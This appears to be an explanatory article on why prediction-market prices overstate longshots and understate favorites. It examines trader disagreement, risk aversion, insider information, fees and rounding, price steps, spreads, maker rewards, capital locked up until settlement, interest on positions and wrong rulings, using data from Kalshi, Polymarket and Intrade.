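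Whether this is a bias depends on whose estimates are right. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that Ali's explanation works if the median estimate matches the true chance. If the eight optimists know something the others don't, 8 cents could be too low.

Manski's bounds on the average belief, *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², come from the two extreme ways to satisfy the equation. The average is lowest if a share *p* of traders have estimates just above the price and everyone else thinks the event is impossible. It is highest if a share *p* are certain the event will happen and everyone else's estimate is just below the price. At a price of 8 cents, the average could be anywhere from 0.6% to 15.4%. Manski adds that the price stays the same if traders revise their estimates partway toward it, because nobody switches sides.

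The result changes if traders stake more when they disagree more with the price. A trader with logarithmic utility, wealth *y* and estimate *q* buys

*y*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*))

If buying No counts as buying a negative number of Yes contracts, purchases must add up to zero across all traders. When wealth is unrelated to belief, that happens only if the price *p* equals the average of the traders' probabilities *q*. Among the 100 traders, the price would be 3 cents. Each optimist would stake about $15, each trader at 1% would stake about $67, and those at 3% would not trade.

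*Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) proved this result and also examined other attitudes to risk, using a standard measure of risk aversion that is 0 for risk-neutral traders and 1 for those with logarithmic utility. When beliefs are spread evenly around their average, traders with values below 1 generally push the price toward 50 cents, as in the favorite-longshot bias, while traders with values above 1 push it toward 0 or 100 cents. So the bias can arise among risk-averse traders if their aversion is mild. *Prediction Market Prices under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) showed that only logarithmic utility makes the price equal the average belief in general.

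Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's assumptions a worst case. When they assumed that beliefs were spread over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the average belief, though the gap was largest near 0 and 1. They also compared market prices with real beliefs, using a contest in which about 1,320 players estimated each team's chances in every NFL game. The prices were farther from 50 cents than the players' average estimates. A risk aversion of about 5 best fit this difference, and it would produce the reverse of the favorite-longshot bias.

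But football games have few true longshots, and traders may not size small bets this carefully. The median trade on Kalshi was $35, and Bürgi and colleagues think it very unlikely that traders choose such stakes by the logarithmic rule. A person who puts $35 on whichever side looks better is more like the trader in Ali's and Manski's model.

Disagreement can also distort a bookmaker's odds. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2024) models competing bookmakers and bettors who disagree but are right on average. The bookmakers' margin deters more people from backing favorites than from backing longshots. This leaves the bookmakers with a riskier mix of bets, and if they dislike risk, they offer worse odds on longshots.

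### Private information

In Shin's explanation, from the early 1990s, bookmakers set their prices to protect themselves from bettors who know more than they do. Suppose one in every 100 buyers of a contract already knows that it will win. To break even, the seller has to charge 2.98 cents for a contract that otherwise has a 2% chance, and 98.02 cents for one that otherwise has a 98% chance. The same share of insiders raises the longshot's price by 49% and the favorite's by about 0.02%.

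Makers on an exchange face a similar danger when they sell to takers. That could explain why takers overpay for longshots, but it doesn't explain well why makers who buy longshots lose money, because they don't pay the marked-up price.

At racetracks, where bettors share a pool of money, private information can produce the bias in two other ways. First, each dollar an informed bettor adds worsens the odds on their whole bet. In an example from Ottaviani and Sørensen, two horses have $50 bet on each, and an insider knows that one of them has a 75% chance of winning. The insider maximizes expected profit by betting $36.60 on that horse, which raises its implied chance to only 63%. A buyer on an exchange has less reason to stop early, because buying another contract at a higher price doesn't raise the cost of those already bought.

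The other is that informed bettors don't know the final odds when they bet, which is the explanation in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*. If many of them back the same horse, it is a better bet than any of them realized, but they only find this out after betting has closed. On an exchange, traders know the price they are paying and can buy again after it moves.

Slow reaction to news is more relevant to event contracts. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) shows that when risk-neutral traders start with different beliefs and can invest only a limited amount, the price moves too little in response to new information. The shortfall is larger when the traders disagree more.

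The condition *p* = 1 − *F*(*p*) shows why. Suppose traders' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the price is 50 cents. Then everyone sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will. A trader who started at 50% now puts the chance at 4.8%. But the price falls only to about 18 cents, because 18% of the traders were confident enough at the start that they still put the chance above 18%. Such wide disagreement is rare, and with less of it the price would fall further. Still, a market can overprice an event that has become unlikely even if every trader has seen the evidence and updated correctly.

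### The Kalshi model

Bürgi and colleagues built a model to find out how much misjudgment would account for the losses on Kalshi. Traders' estimates of an event with true chance *q* follow a bell curve centered on

average belief = *q* + *β*(0.5 − *q*).

If *β* is 0, traders are right on average. If it is positive, the average shifts toward 50%.

Each trader buys one contract of a standard size and trades in whichever way they expect to be most profitable. Accepting an existing offer guarantees the purchase but costs more, partly because of a fee. Posting an offer gets a better price, but nobody may accept it. Traders with extreme beliefs don't want to risk missing out, so they accept offers and are called takers. Those with moderate beliefs post offers and are called makers, and some in the middle are willing to post offers on both sides.

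Bürgi and colleagues tried many combinations of settings, comparing the model's returns with actual returns for makers and takers in ten price bands. Different mixes of disagreement and matching rates fit about equally well, but *β* was between 0.06 and 0.12 in all of the best-fitting 5% of combinations. Their preferred version has a *β* of 0.09, a 60% chance that a posted offer finds a taker, and beliefs with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points.

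Such a small *β* can cause large losses because it adds the most percentage points where the true chance is smallest. The last column shows the average return if the price equaled the average belief, ignoring fees and spreads.

| True chance | Average belief (*β* = 0.09) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4% | −82% |
| 2% | 6.3% | −68% |
| 10% | 13.6% | −26% |
| 30% | 31.8% | −6% |
| 90% | 86.4% | +4% |
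| 98% | 93.7% | +5% |

With a *β* of 0, the model predicts that makers always profit from takers' extreme beliefs and earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, but makers actually lost money on cheap contracts. In the model, if an overconfident taker pays 97 cents for a No contract worth 95 cents, the taker loses about 2%. The maker gets a Yes contract worth 5 cents for 3 cents, a gain of 67%.

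Bürgi and colleagues conclude that traders must be biased on average, but this depends on their assumption that everyone buys the same number of contracts. The 100 traders in the earlier example would set a price of 8 cents if each staked a fixed budget, 3 cents if they had logarithmic utility, and 1 cent if each bought a single contract and there were no fees or spread. With fixed budgets, disagreement alone makes longshots too expensive for both makers and takers, so a model of Kalshi with fixed budgets might need a smaller *β* or none. Bürgi and colleagues' model also assumes that traders care only about profit, so if real traders like longshots for other reasons, the estimate of *β* will be higher even if they aren't mistaken about the odds.

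The formula is also unreliable for individual prices near 0. With a *β* of 0.09, the average belief can't fall below 4.5%, even for an impossible event. When the true chance is 2%, the bell curve gives more than a quarter of the traders a negative probability. In the model, these traders buy No at once, like other very confident traders. These flaws matter little when the formula is used to match average returns across a 10-cent price band, but they mean the formula can't turn a 2-cent price into a probability.

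### Why other traders don't remove the bias

Makers profited from contracts priced at 50 cents or more, often within days, so other traders had a reason to bid up these contracts. Bürgi and colleagues give three possible reasons why they didn't.

One possible explanation is that the markets are small. Even in the most heavily traded tenth of Kalshi contracts, the average total volume was only about $526,000, and far less was on offer at any one time. This might keep large investors away. But on Polymarket, longshot losses were largest in the contracts that had already traded the most, so a lack of money can't fully explain the losses there.

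Another is risk, since the makers' average return of 2.6% on these contracts came with a standard deviation of 33%. Spreading the money equally over 1,000 independent contracts would reduce the standard deviation to about one percentage point. Bürgi and colleagues cite Samuelson's argument that someone who would refuse one such gamble should also refuse a series of them. But a trader with logarithmic utility and no other stake in the event would put at least a little money into any bet with a positive expected profit. Risk therefore explains small stakes better than it explains staying out altogether.

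The last is that traders may not have known about the bias, which nobody had yet documented on Kalshi. Bürgi and colleagues note that other market anomalies have tended to disappear after publication, and it is not yet known whether this one will.

### People who keep buying longshots

If a taste for longshots drives the bias, some people should buy them repeatedly. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for such people on Polymarket. Each month, they ranked accounts by the share of their spending over the previous six months that went to contracts below 10 cents, compared with what their trading volume and choice of subjects would predict. The top tenth supplied 26.6% of the money spent on longshots the following month. Six months later, 30.4% of those accounts were still in the top tenth, three times the share expected by chance.

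These habitual buyers lost 21.96% on their longshots, compared with 20.33% for other buyers. The habitual buyers' share of the gross losses, 22.6%, was smaller than their share of the spending. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe see no support in these results for the idea that an identifiable group with unusual tastes sustains the bias.

The finding shows that habitual buyers aren't much worse than others at picking longshots, but it is weak evidence about whether they make longshots expensive. Everyone who buys the same contract at the same price gets the same return, whether they bought it for fun, by mistake or after careful research. If habitual buyers push a price from 2 cents to 3, an occasional buyer who pays 3 cents loses just as much. Other accounts supplied almost three-quarters of the longshot money, which is stronger evidence against the idea that a small group of enthusiasts makes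 longshots expensive.

Inexperience doesn't explain the losses either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided accounts into five groups by past activity and time on the platform, and all five lost money on longshots. The least experienced lost 38% and the most experienced 22%.

These results would make sense if each longshot's price depended on whoever was most optimistic about that event. Those people could differ from one contract to the next, so the losses wouldn't fall mainly on habitual buyers or beginners. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider this possibility, which goes back to Ali's work on disagreement, but do not test it.

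## Fees, price steps and spreads

Traders who know exactly how likely an event is may still leave its price wrong, because correcting it costs money. They pay the exchange a fee, they can trade only at the prices it allows, and they lose the gap between bids and asks if they trade at once. These costs are small, but they can exceed the profit from correcting a price near 0 or 1, which is also small.

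### What a buyer needs to break even

A fee schedule that Kalshi filed with the CFTC sets the taker's fee at 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars. Kalshi charges no further fee at settlement. The trade news site InGame, which last checked US platforms' fees in September 2026, reports that this formula has not changed since Kalshi opened.

A taker therefore pays *P* + 0.07*P*(1 − *P*) for a contract that pays $1 with probability *q*, and breaks even when

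*q* = *P* + 0.07*P*(1 − *P*).

| Price | Fee per contract | Break-even chance | Fee as share of price | Fee as share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.33 cents | 5.33% | 6.65% | 0.35% |
| 50 cents | 1.75 cents | 51.75% | 3.50% | 3.50% |
| 95 cents | 0.33 cents | 95.33% | 0.35% | 6.65% |
| 99 cents | 0.07 cents | 99.07% | 0.07% | 6.93% |

The fee is the same at 5 and 95 cents. It is nearly 7% of the longshot buyer's stake and less than 0.4% of the favorite buyer's. But the favorite buyer can gain at most 5 cents, and the fee takes nearly 7% of that.

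This fee alone doesn't make longshots too expensive. Suppose Yes trades at 5 cents and there is no spread. Takers gain by buying Yes only if the true chance is above 5.33%, and by buying No only if it is below 4.67%. Between those values they have no reason to trade, so the price can be wrong by up to a third of a percentage point in either direction.

Kalshi now charges makers as well as takers in some markets (Kalshi, *Fees*). Makers at first paid a flat 0.25 cents per contract, which InGame notes was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract. Kalshi later replaced this with a quarter of the taker's fee. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*, reports that since August 21, 2026, makers have paid half the taker's rate on most parlays, which pay only if several events all happen.

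Polymarket uses the same formula with lower rates. Since November 20, 2026, its main site has charged takers a rate of 0.05 for elections and sports, 0.01 for other politics and the weather, and nothing for geopolitics. Makers pay no fees. On a contract priced at 5 cents, a taker pays 0.24 cents at the higher rate and 0.05 cents at the lower one. The previous rates were 0.04 for all politics and 0.07 for crypto, most of which now has a rate of 0.01. An estimate of how much fees distort Polymarket's prices can therefore go out of date within months.

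### Rounding up small orders

Kalshi's filed schedule rounds the fee on an order up to the next cent. For 100 contracts at 5 cents, rounding raises the fee only from 33.25 to 34 cents. For a single contract at that price, it raises the fee from 0.33 cents to 1 cent, so the buyer pays 6 cents and needs a 6% chance to break even. The fee on one 1-cent contract doubles the cost. Someone who buys one contract at 99 cents pays a dollar in total and can't make a profit even if the event is certain.

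Kalshi's current rules work slightly differently. Ordinary customers' balances change only in whole cents, so Kalshi rounds up the price and fee together. In its example, a purchase at 5.5 cents with a fee of 0.36 cents costs 6 cents. If an order trades in several pieces, Kalshi tracks the excess from rounding and refunds it in whole cents, so the total fee on three 5-cent contracts that trade one at a time is 1 cent instead of 3.

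### Flat fees and charges on winnings

Other platforms charge fees that affect extreme prices more. InGame lists a flat fee of 2 cents per contract at Robinhood and 2% of the payout on winning contracts at FanDuel Predicts. PredictIt, an older US exchange, takes 10% of the net profit on a winning trade, according to Prediction Hunt's *Prediction Market Fee Calculator*.

With a charge of *t* on profit, a winner keeps (1 − *t*)(1 − *P*) and a loser still loses *P*. The buyer breaks even when

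*q* = *P*/(1 − *t*(1 − *P*)).

The effect of a withdrawal fee on a bet depends on whether the money is already in the account. Suppose an exchange keeps 5% of every withdrawal. A trader who deposits money for one bet and then withdraws the winnings gets 95 cents from a winning contract, so the break-even chance is *P*/0.95. If the money is already in the account, the fee doesn't affect the choice, because the trader will pay 5% on it with or without the bet.

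The table applies each charge to a contract that the buyer holds until settlement, without rounding.

| Charge | Break-even at 5 cents | At 50 cents | At 95 cents | At 99 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) | 5.33% | 51.75% | 95.33% | 99.07% |
| 10% of profit | 5.52% | 52.63% | 95.48% | 99.10% |
| Flat 2 cents | 7.00% | 52.00% | 97.00% | No profit possible |
| 2% of payout | 5.10% | 51.02% | 96.94% | No profit possible |
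| 5% of withdrawals, new money | 5.26% | 52.63% | No profit possible | No profit possible |

The 10% charge on profit distorts extreme prices only slightly more than Kalshi's formula does, because the profit on a favorite is small. The withdrawal charge is the worst of the fees for favorites. It also keeps longshots expensive, since a trader who thinks a 5-cent Yes is worthless has to buy No at 95 cents, and would make no profit on newly deposited money even if the event were impossible. The 2% charge on payouts has a similar but smaller effect, and can make it unprofitable to bet against a Yes priced at 2 cents or less.

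A flat fee deters buyers at both ends of the price range. A 2-cent fee adds 40% to the price of a 5-cent contract and takes 40% of the possible gain on a 95-cent one.

### The lowest price anyone can quote

During the years that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi allowed only whole-cent prices from 1 to 99 cents. If an event had a 0.1% chance, the lowest possible price of a Yes contract was ten times its value, and anyone who bought at that price lost 90% on average. A No contract was worth 99.9 cents but could not cost more than 99. These limits produce the favorite-longshot bias at the ends of the range even if every trader knows the true chance. If nobody wants Yes at 1 cent, trading stops, and a site that displays the last trade still shows 1% or more.

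The size of the steps matters less away from the ends. A 2.4% chance might trade at 2 or 3 cents, an error of less than a cent in either direction. Based on the fitted line for Kalshi, a 5-cent Yes was overpriced by about 1.6 cents on average, which is more than one step.

Kalshi has since introduced finer price steps, which it said were meant to make prices more accurate near 0% and 100%. Every market had one-cent steps when Kalshi announced the plan. By November 25, 2026, steps ranged from 1 cent down to 0.01 cents, and Kalshi chose them separately for each market. Most scales that mix step sizes use finer steps below 10 cents and above 90 cents. Parlays have the finest steps, 0.01 cents below 1 cent and above 99 cents, so their prices can represent a chance of 1 in 10,000. Anyone reading a 1-cent price therefore needs to check whether that market allowed lower prices.

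Polymarket also allows prices between whole cents in at least some markets, since an example in its rewards rules includes offers at 48.5 and 50.5 cents.

Smaller price steps help small orders less, because Kalshi still rounds ordinary customers' balances to whole cents. Ten contracts at 0.1 cents each should cost 1 cent plus a fee of 0.07 cents, but the buyer pays 2 cents. On an order for 1,000 contracts, the fee is only 7% of the price.

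### Spreads near zero

InGame reports typical spreads of 1 to 2 cents in busy markets and 5 to 10 cents or more in quiet ones. With a two-cent spread, buying at 51 cents and immediately selling at 49 loses 4% of the purchase price before fees, while buying at 3 cents and selling at 1 loses 67%. If the event's true chance is 1%, the spread is twice the contract's expected value.

A wide spread also misleads readers who use the midpoint. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, sellers ask 6 cents for Yes, and nobody bids. Counting the missing bid as zero, the midpoint is 3 cents, three times the true chance. A wide spread around 50 cents can extend equally far in both directions, so the midpoint can still be right, but near 0 the spread can extend only upward because bids can't be negative. The midpoint is always at least half the spread, so a longshot in a quiet market looks likelier than it is.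 For the same reason, a favorite looks less likely than it is.

### Payments for posting offers

To narrow spreads, some exchanges pay makers to post offers. Polymarket checks the order book about once a minute and scores the offers in eligible markets. An offer at a distance *s* from the midpoint, in a market where offers count up to a distance *v*, earns

((*v* − *s*)/*v*)² × the number of contracts.

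If *v* is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent from the midpoint earns 44% as much as one at the midpoint, and an offer 2 cents away earns 11%. Makers who post on only one side can earn a reduced reward when the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, but nothing when it is outside that range. Another exchange, Gemini, began a program on November 10, 2026 that requires offers on both sides at every price.

A maker who wants the reward on a longshot therefore has to bid for it. Suppose Yes has a 0.1% chance, and a maker bids 1 cent each for 1,000 contracts. If someone sells the maker all 1,000, the maker pays $10 for contracts that are worth $1 on average. The maker may still post the bid if the rewards exceed the expected loss. While the bid is in place, nobody sells Yes for less than 1 cent, although it is worth 0.1 cents.

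Rewards could also explain why makers accept losses on cheap contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe leave rewards out of the returns they calculate, so some makers on Polymarket may have lost less than the figures suggest. Kalshi also offered incentives to participants who met certain quoting obligations. Its *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* took effect in March 2024, partway through the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied. But they found the bias in every year from 2021 on, so this program can't have created it.

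### Whether fees cause the bias

Bürgi and colleagues' results give several reasons to doubt that fees are the main cause:

- At 5 cents, the fitted line for Kalshi implies an average loss of 31% before the fee and 36% after it, so the fee accounts for only a small part of the taker's loss.
- Makers paid no fees until after April 2025, but they still lost money on cheap contracts.
- The fee is never more than 7% of the price, before rounding. The gap between the average returns of makers and takers was about 22 percentage points, and the fee can explain less than a third of it.

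Polymarket is a further test, because it charged no fees for most of its history. According to the data company Dune, it introduced its first taker fees on January 7, 2026, on short-term crypto contracts and some sports. *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, by pineanalytics, describes their extension to nearly all subjects on March 30. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied trades up to March 29, the day before that extension, and found that longshot losses persisted in markets with no reported fees. Markets with and without fees cover different subjects, so comparing them can't measure the effect of fees precisely, but it shows that the losses don't depend on fees.

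Polymarket had the bias even though it charged no fees. The Iowa Electronic Markets also charged no fees and had no bias, but they differed from other markets in other ways too, so their lack of bias isn't strong evidence that fees cause it.

Fees can still explain why small errors persist. In the prime minister's case, with No at 97 cents and a true chance of 2%, a large buyer of No would expect to gain 1 cent per contract before Kalshi's fee of 0.2 cents. After the fee, the expected return is 0.8%, and the buyer has to wait up to four months for it. On a single contract, the fee rounds up to a full cent, which cancels the expected gain.

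## Money locked up until settlement, and the risk of a wrong ruling

In the prime minister's case, the buyer of No can earn 0.8% over four months, or about 2.5% a year. A bond that yields 4% pays more, without the risk of losing the whole stake if the prime minister resigns. So a trader can be sure that Yes is too expensive and still decline to bet against it. The longer the wait until settlement, the further the price can rise above the true probability before anyone has a reason to correct it.

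### The price floor under a longshot

Suppose Yes has a true chance *q* and a price *P*, and the contract settles in *T* years. Ignoring fees, a buyer of No pays 1 − *P* and receives $1 with probability 1 − *q*. A buyer who wants a yearly return of *r* needs

1 − *q* ≥ (1 − *P*)(1 + *r*)^*T*.

The lowest Yes price at which this buyer will bet against the event is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

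With a true chance of 0.1% and a required return of 4% a year, the floor is about 3.9 cents for a one-year contract and 0.4 cents for a one-month contract. The table gives the floor in cents for other cases at the same required return.

| True chance | Ten days | One month | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| 3% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.3 |

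An event with a 1% chance is ten times as likely as one with a 0.1% chance, but a year before settlement their price floors differ by less than a cent.

The floor alone doesn't determine the price, which also depends on demand for Yes. A trader who puts the chance at 0.1% and wants 4% a year would pay less than 0.1 cents for Yes, would buy No only if Yes cost at least 3.9 cents, and would do nothing at prices in between. A few people who want Yes for some other reason can then hold the price at 2 or 3 cents, because nobody has a financial reason to push it down.

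For the same reason, favorites trade below their probabilities. A No contract with a 99.9% chance of paying $1 in a year is worth at most 96.1 cents to someone who wants a 4% annual return.

### Why waiting pushes prices toward 50 cents

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, modeled a market in which traders dislike waiting for their money. As in Manski's model, the traders are risk-neutral and have fixed budgets. Let *d* be the amount at settlement that a trader values as much as $1 today, so *d* = (1 + *r*)^*T*. A trader with estimate *q* buys Yes only if *q* is above *Pd*, and No only if *q* is below 1 − (1 − *P*)*d*. Traders whose estimates lie between these two values stay out.

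If *d* is 1.1 and Yes costs 20 cents, everyone with an estimate between 12% and 22% stays out. That range extends eight points below the price but only two above it, because a No buyer ties up 80 cents and a Yes buyer ties up 20. If Yes costs 80 cents, the range is 78% to 88%. If Yes costs 5 cents, even a trader certain that the event won't happen has no reason to buy No.

These absences can move the price. In the earlier example, 100 traders had $100 each. Sixty put the chance at 1%, 32 at 3% and 8 at 18%, and the price was 8 cents when they wanted no return for waiting. Suppose the contract runs long enough that they all want a 10% return. The 32 traders at 3% then drop out. Although nobody's estimate has changed, the price rises to about 11.8 cents, where the eight optimists' money balances that of the 60 remaining pessimists.

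Page and Clemen proved more generally that a small increase in *d* raises a longshot's price if more traders have estimates just below that price than just above it, as with most bell-shaped sets of beliefs. For favorites, it lowers the price. Waiting therefore adds to the bias that disagreement causes in Manski's model.

They tested the prediction on 1,787 Intrade markets with 512,612 trades. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007, and nearly all of them ran for more than a month. Contracts priced at 20 cents won 15.3% of the time, and contracts priced at 80 cents won 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before expiry than in later ones, in both political and other markets. Trading volume made no significant difference.

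Ordinary interest rates are too low to explain errors this large. Someone who bought No at 80 cents when the true chance of Yes was 15.3% would gain 5.9% on average. The markets lasted an average of 205 days, so that is about 11% a year. Page and Clemen also tested a trading rule on the later half of their markets, buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those below. The rule returned 9.55%, and it would take a discount rate of about 25% a year to cancel that gain.

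Traders might demand such high returns if they could use the money for other bets before settlement. Page and Clemen give the example of a skilled trader who earns 2% per trade. Five trades in a row would earn more than 10%, which the trader gives up if the money is stuck in a one-year contract. This could explain why the bias persisted even though Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000.

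Prices far from settlement also reflect less information, so calibration might improve over time because news arrives rather than because the wait gets shorter. Page and Clemen acknowledge this possibility, and their data can't rule it out.

#### Prices at the very ends

The model fails close to 0 and 1. It implies that nobody buys a favorite priced above 1/*d*, which is about 95 cents for a one-year contract at 5% interest. But people on Intrade traded at such prices a year or more before settlement. The model also predicts a large bias near 0 and 1, but the measured calibration curve returned to the 45-degree line there.

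Page and Clemen suggest that traders differ in patience, so only the most patient ones trade at extreme prices. They don't find this fully satisfying, since no rational trader should accept less than the market interest rate. Other people may trade there because they enjoy gambling on a particular event, or because they want to use the price to send a message to the public. The largest possible error in percentage points also shrinks near 0 and 1, so the curve has to approach the line there whatever traders do.

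This last explanation matters most for interpreting a longshot's price. A curve can look accurate at 1 cent even if the true chance is 0.1%, which would make the price ten times too high. The method was also too coarse to settle the question, because its estimate at each price used trades up to 10 cents away. So the Intrade data, though good evidence about 20-cent contracts, are weak evidence about 2-cent ones.

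### The return of Jesus Christ

In March 2025, Yes traded at about 3 cents in Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, though almost nobody expected it to happen. With a true chance of zero, a required annual return of 4% and nine months to wait, the floor formula gives 2.9 cents. At the market price, according to Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*, a trader betting on No had to put up $971,000 to make $29,000.

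This explains why people didn't bet more on No, but not why anyone bought Yes. Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, considered whether the buyers were sincere believers, were joking or hoped for a mistaken ruling, and found none of these explanations convincing. He preferred the theory of Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader, that the Yes buyers were betting that No holders would later want their cash back to bet on something more exciting. The No holders would then have to sell cheaply, which would push up the price of Yes. Someone who bought Yes at 3 cents and sold at 6 would double their money even if the chance of the Second Coming stayed the same.

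Neyman's precedent was a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state. In late October 2024 it traded at about 0.3 cents, although Neyman put her chance at 0.1%. On election day the price rose to about 1.5 cents, because holders of No shares urgently wanted cash for other election bets. Anyone who had bought Yes in October could sell it for five times what they paid. Someone who read the price as a probability would have thought Harris's chances had improved fivefold.

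By then the wait in Kentucky was very short. At 4% a year, two days add only about 0.02 cents to the floor. A buyer of No at 98.5 cents could expect to gain 1.4% almost at once, yet too few people took the offer. So the return that matters is what a dollar already on the exchange could earn there, which on a busy night can be far above any bank's interest rate.

Richardson's theory is plausible but unproven, since nobody knows what the Yes buyers were thinking. Polymarket also rewards market makers for posting offers on both sides of a longshot, which gave some Yes buyers another reason to bid. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that traders wagered about $3.3 million on the contract over the year, most of it on No, which paid a 5.5% annual gain.

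### Interest and early release of collateral

An exchange can lower the floor by paying interest on open positions. Suppose it pays a yearly rate *i* on what the buyer of No spent, whatever the outcome. For a one-year contract, the floor becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r* − *i*).

If the true chance is 0.1% and the buyer requires a 4% return, earning 3.5% interest lowers the price floor from 3.9 to 0.6 cents. If the buyer could earn 10% elsewhere, the same interest lowers it only from 9.2 to 6.2 cents.

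Both large exchanges now pay interest, on different terms. Kalshi began paying 4.05% in October 2024. As of early December 2026, it pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to eligible users in the United States and its territories who keep an average of at least $250 in their accounts. Because idle cash earns the same rate, a trader whose money is already on Kalshi gives up no interest by buying No.

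Polymarket pays 4.00% a year on the value of positions, but only in eligible markets. Polymarket says the interest is meant "to keep long-term pricing accurate". In March 2026, it listed 13 eligible events, including the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. Most longshots were not on the list. Either exchange can change its rate at any time, so a trader can't lock in the interest for the life of a contract.

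Polymarket's selective approach may even raise prices elsewhere. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) worry that a trader can collect the 4% without taking a position on the event, by holding equal amounts of Yes and No in an eligible market, and would then want at least 4% from any other contract. They don't yet see this effect clearly in the data.

Releasing collateral early also helps, as Kalshi does for traders who hold No on several candidates for one job. If a trader holds No on seven of eight candidates, Kalshi returns $6 immediately and holds only the last dollar until settlement. Discounted at 4% a year, a single No contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth 3.8 cents less than $1 today. Spread over the seven contracts, that discount is only about 0.5 cents each.

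Polymarket offers such a conversion in some event groups. Gebele and Matthes compared the highest prices of near-certain contracts with and without it. Prices were closer to $1 where traders could convert, and closer still in groups with more outcomes, as the arithmetic implies. Kalshi's prices were also closer to $1 than prices for Polymarket contracts without conversion. Kalshi's broader interest payments may explain this, but the two exchanges differ in many other ways.

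### Wrong rulings and failed platforms

A contract pays according to the platform's ruling, which is usually but not always the same as what happened. Suppose the platform gets a ruling wrong with probability *e*, in either direction. Yes then pays with probability

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*.

If an event's true chance is 0.1% and the chance of a wrong ruling is 1%, Yes pays 1.1% of the time. The fair price is then 1.1 cents, which implies a probability eleven times the true one. If the true chance were 0.01%, the fair price would be 1.01 cents, so a reader could hardly tell from the price whether the event's chance was one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. The same error rate doesn't change the fair price when the event has a 50% chance.

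On Polymarket, anyone can propose a ruling, which becomes final if nobody disputes it within two hours. A disputed ruling can go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) explains that the scheme is meant to give these voters a financial incentive to rule honestly. But *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) points out that a few large holders have much of the voting power and can sway the result.

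Disputes are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. The share of wrong rulings could be higher or lower, because many disputed rulings are right and a wrong one can pass without a dispute. But even if only one ruling in a thousand were wrong, an error would be as likely as an event with a probability of 0.1%.

The risk also varies between contracts, depending on how well their terms fit what happens. In the market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true. In March 2025, a market on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine settled as Yes although the two countries hadn't made the deal. That market had a trading volume of about $7 million, and many of its traders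 protested.

Neyman doubted that a wrong ruling could explain a 3% price for the return of Jesus Christ, because Polymarket would have harmed its reputation badly by letting such a ruling stand. That seems right for 3%, but even a small chance of a wrong ruling could matter to someone who wants to know whether an event's probability is 0.1% or 0.5%.

The failure of a platform affects prices differently. A wrong ruling takes money from one trader and gives it to the other, so it makes a longshot more valuable. If the exchange collapses and pays nobody, both sides lose their stakes, and the No buyer has far more at stake. With a chance *f* of collapse, the floor becomes

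*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

For a one-year contract with a true chance of 0.1% and a required return of 4%, a 1% chance that the exchange will collapse raises the floor from 3.9 to 4.9 cents. This increase applies only to traders who would have to bring in new money, because those who would leave their cash on the exchange anyway face the same risk whether they trade or not.

### How much of the bias comes from waiting

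Gebele and Matthes tried to directly measure the effect of waiting for settlement. They selected Polymarket markets that had been open for at least two weeks and in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days. They used the highest prices at each length of time before settlement to estimate the yearly return that holders of nearly certain contracts received. It averaged between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on how close to the highest price they set the cutoff.

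They then looked at all prices of 90 cents or more in markets without conversion. The gap between win rate and price grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every 100 days left until settlement. Adjusting the prices for the estimated returns removed 48% to 88% of this growth. The adjustment worked at least as well when they estimated the returns from one set of events and applied them to another.

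The upper end of that range probably overstates the compensation for waiting. Some of the contracts were not certain to pay, so the estimated return also includes compensation for that uncertainty and for the risk of a wrong ruling. Gebele and Matthes also left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply, which removes some of the favorites that lost and makes the remaining ones look too cheap.

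In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) ran an experiment in which language models traded contracts whose true probabilities he knew. He gave them the same information whether settlement was four days or two years away, so lack of news couldn't explain any difference. The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points of bias, much less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points he takes from Page and Clemen's data.

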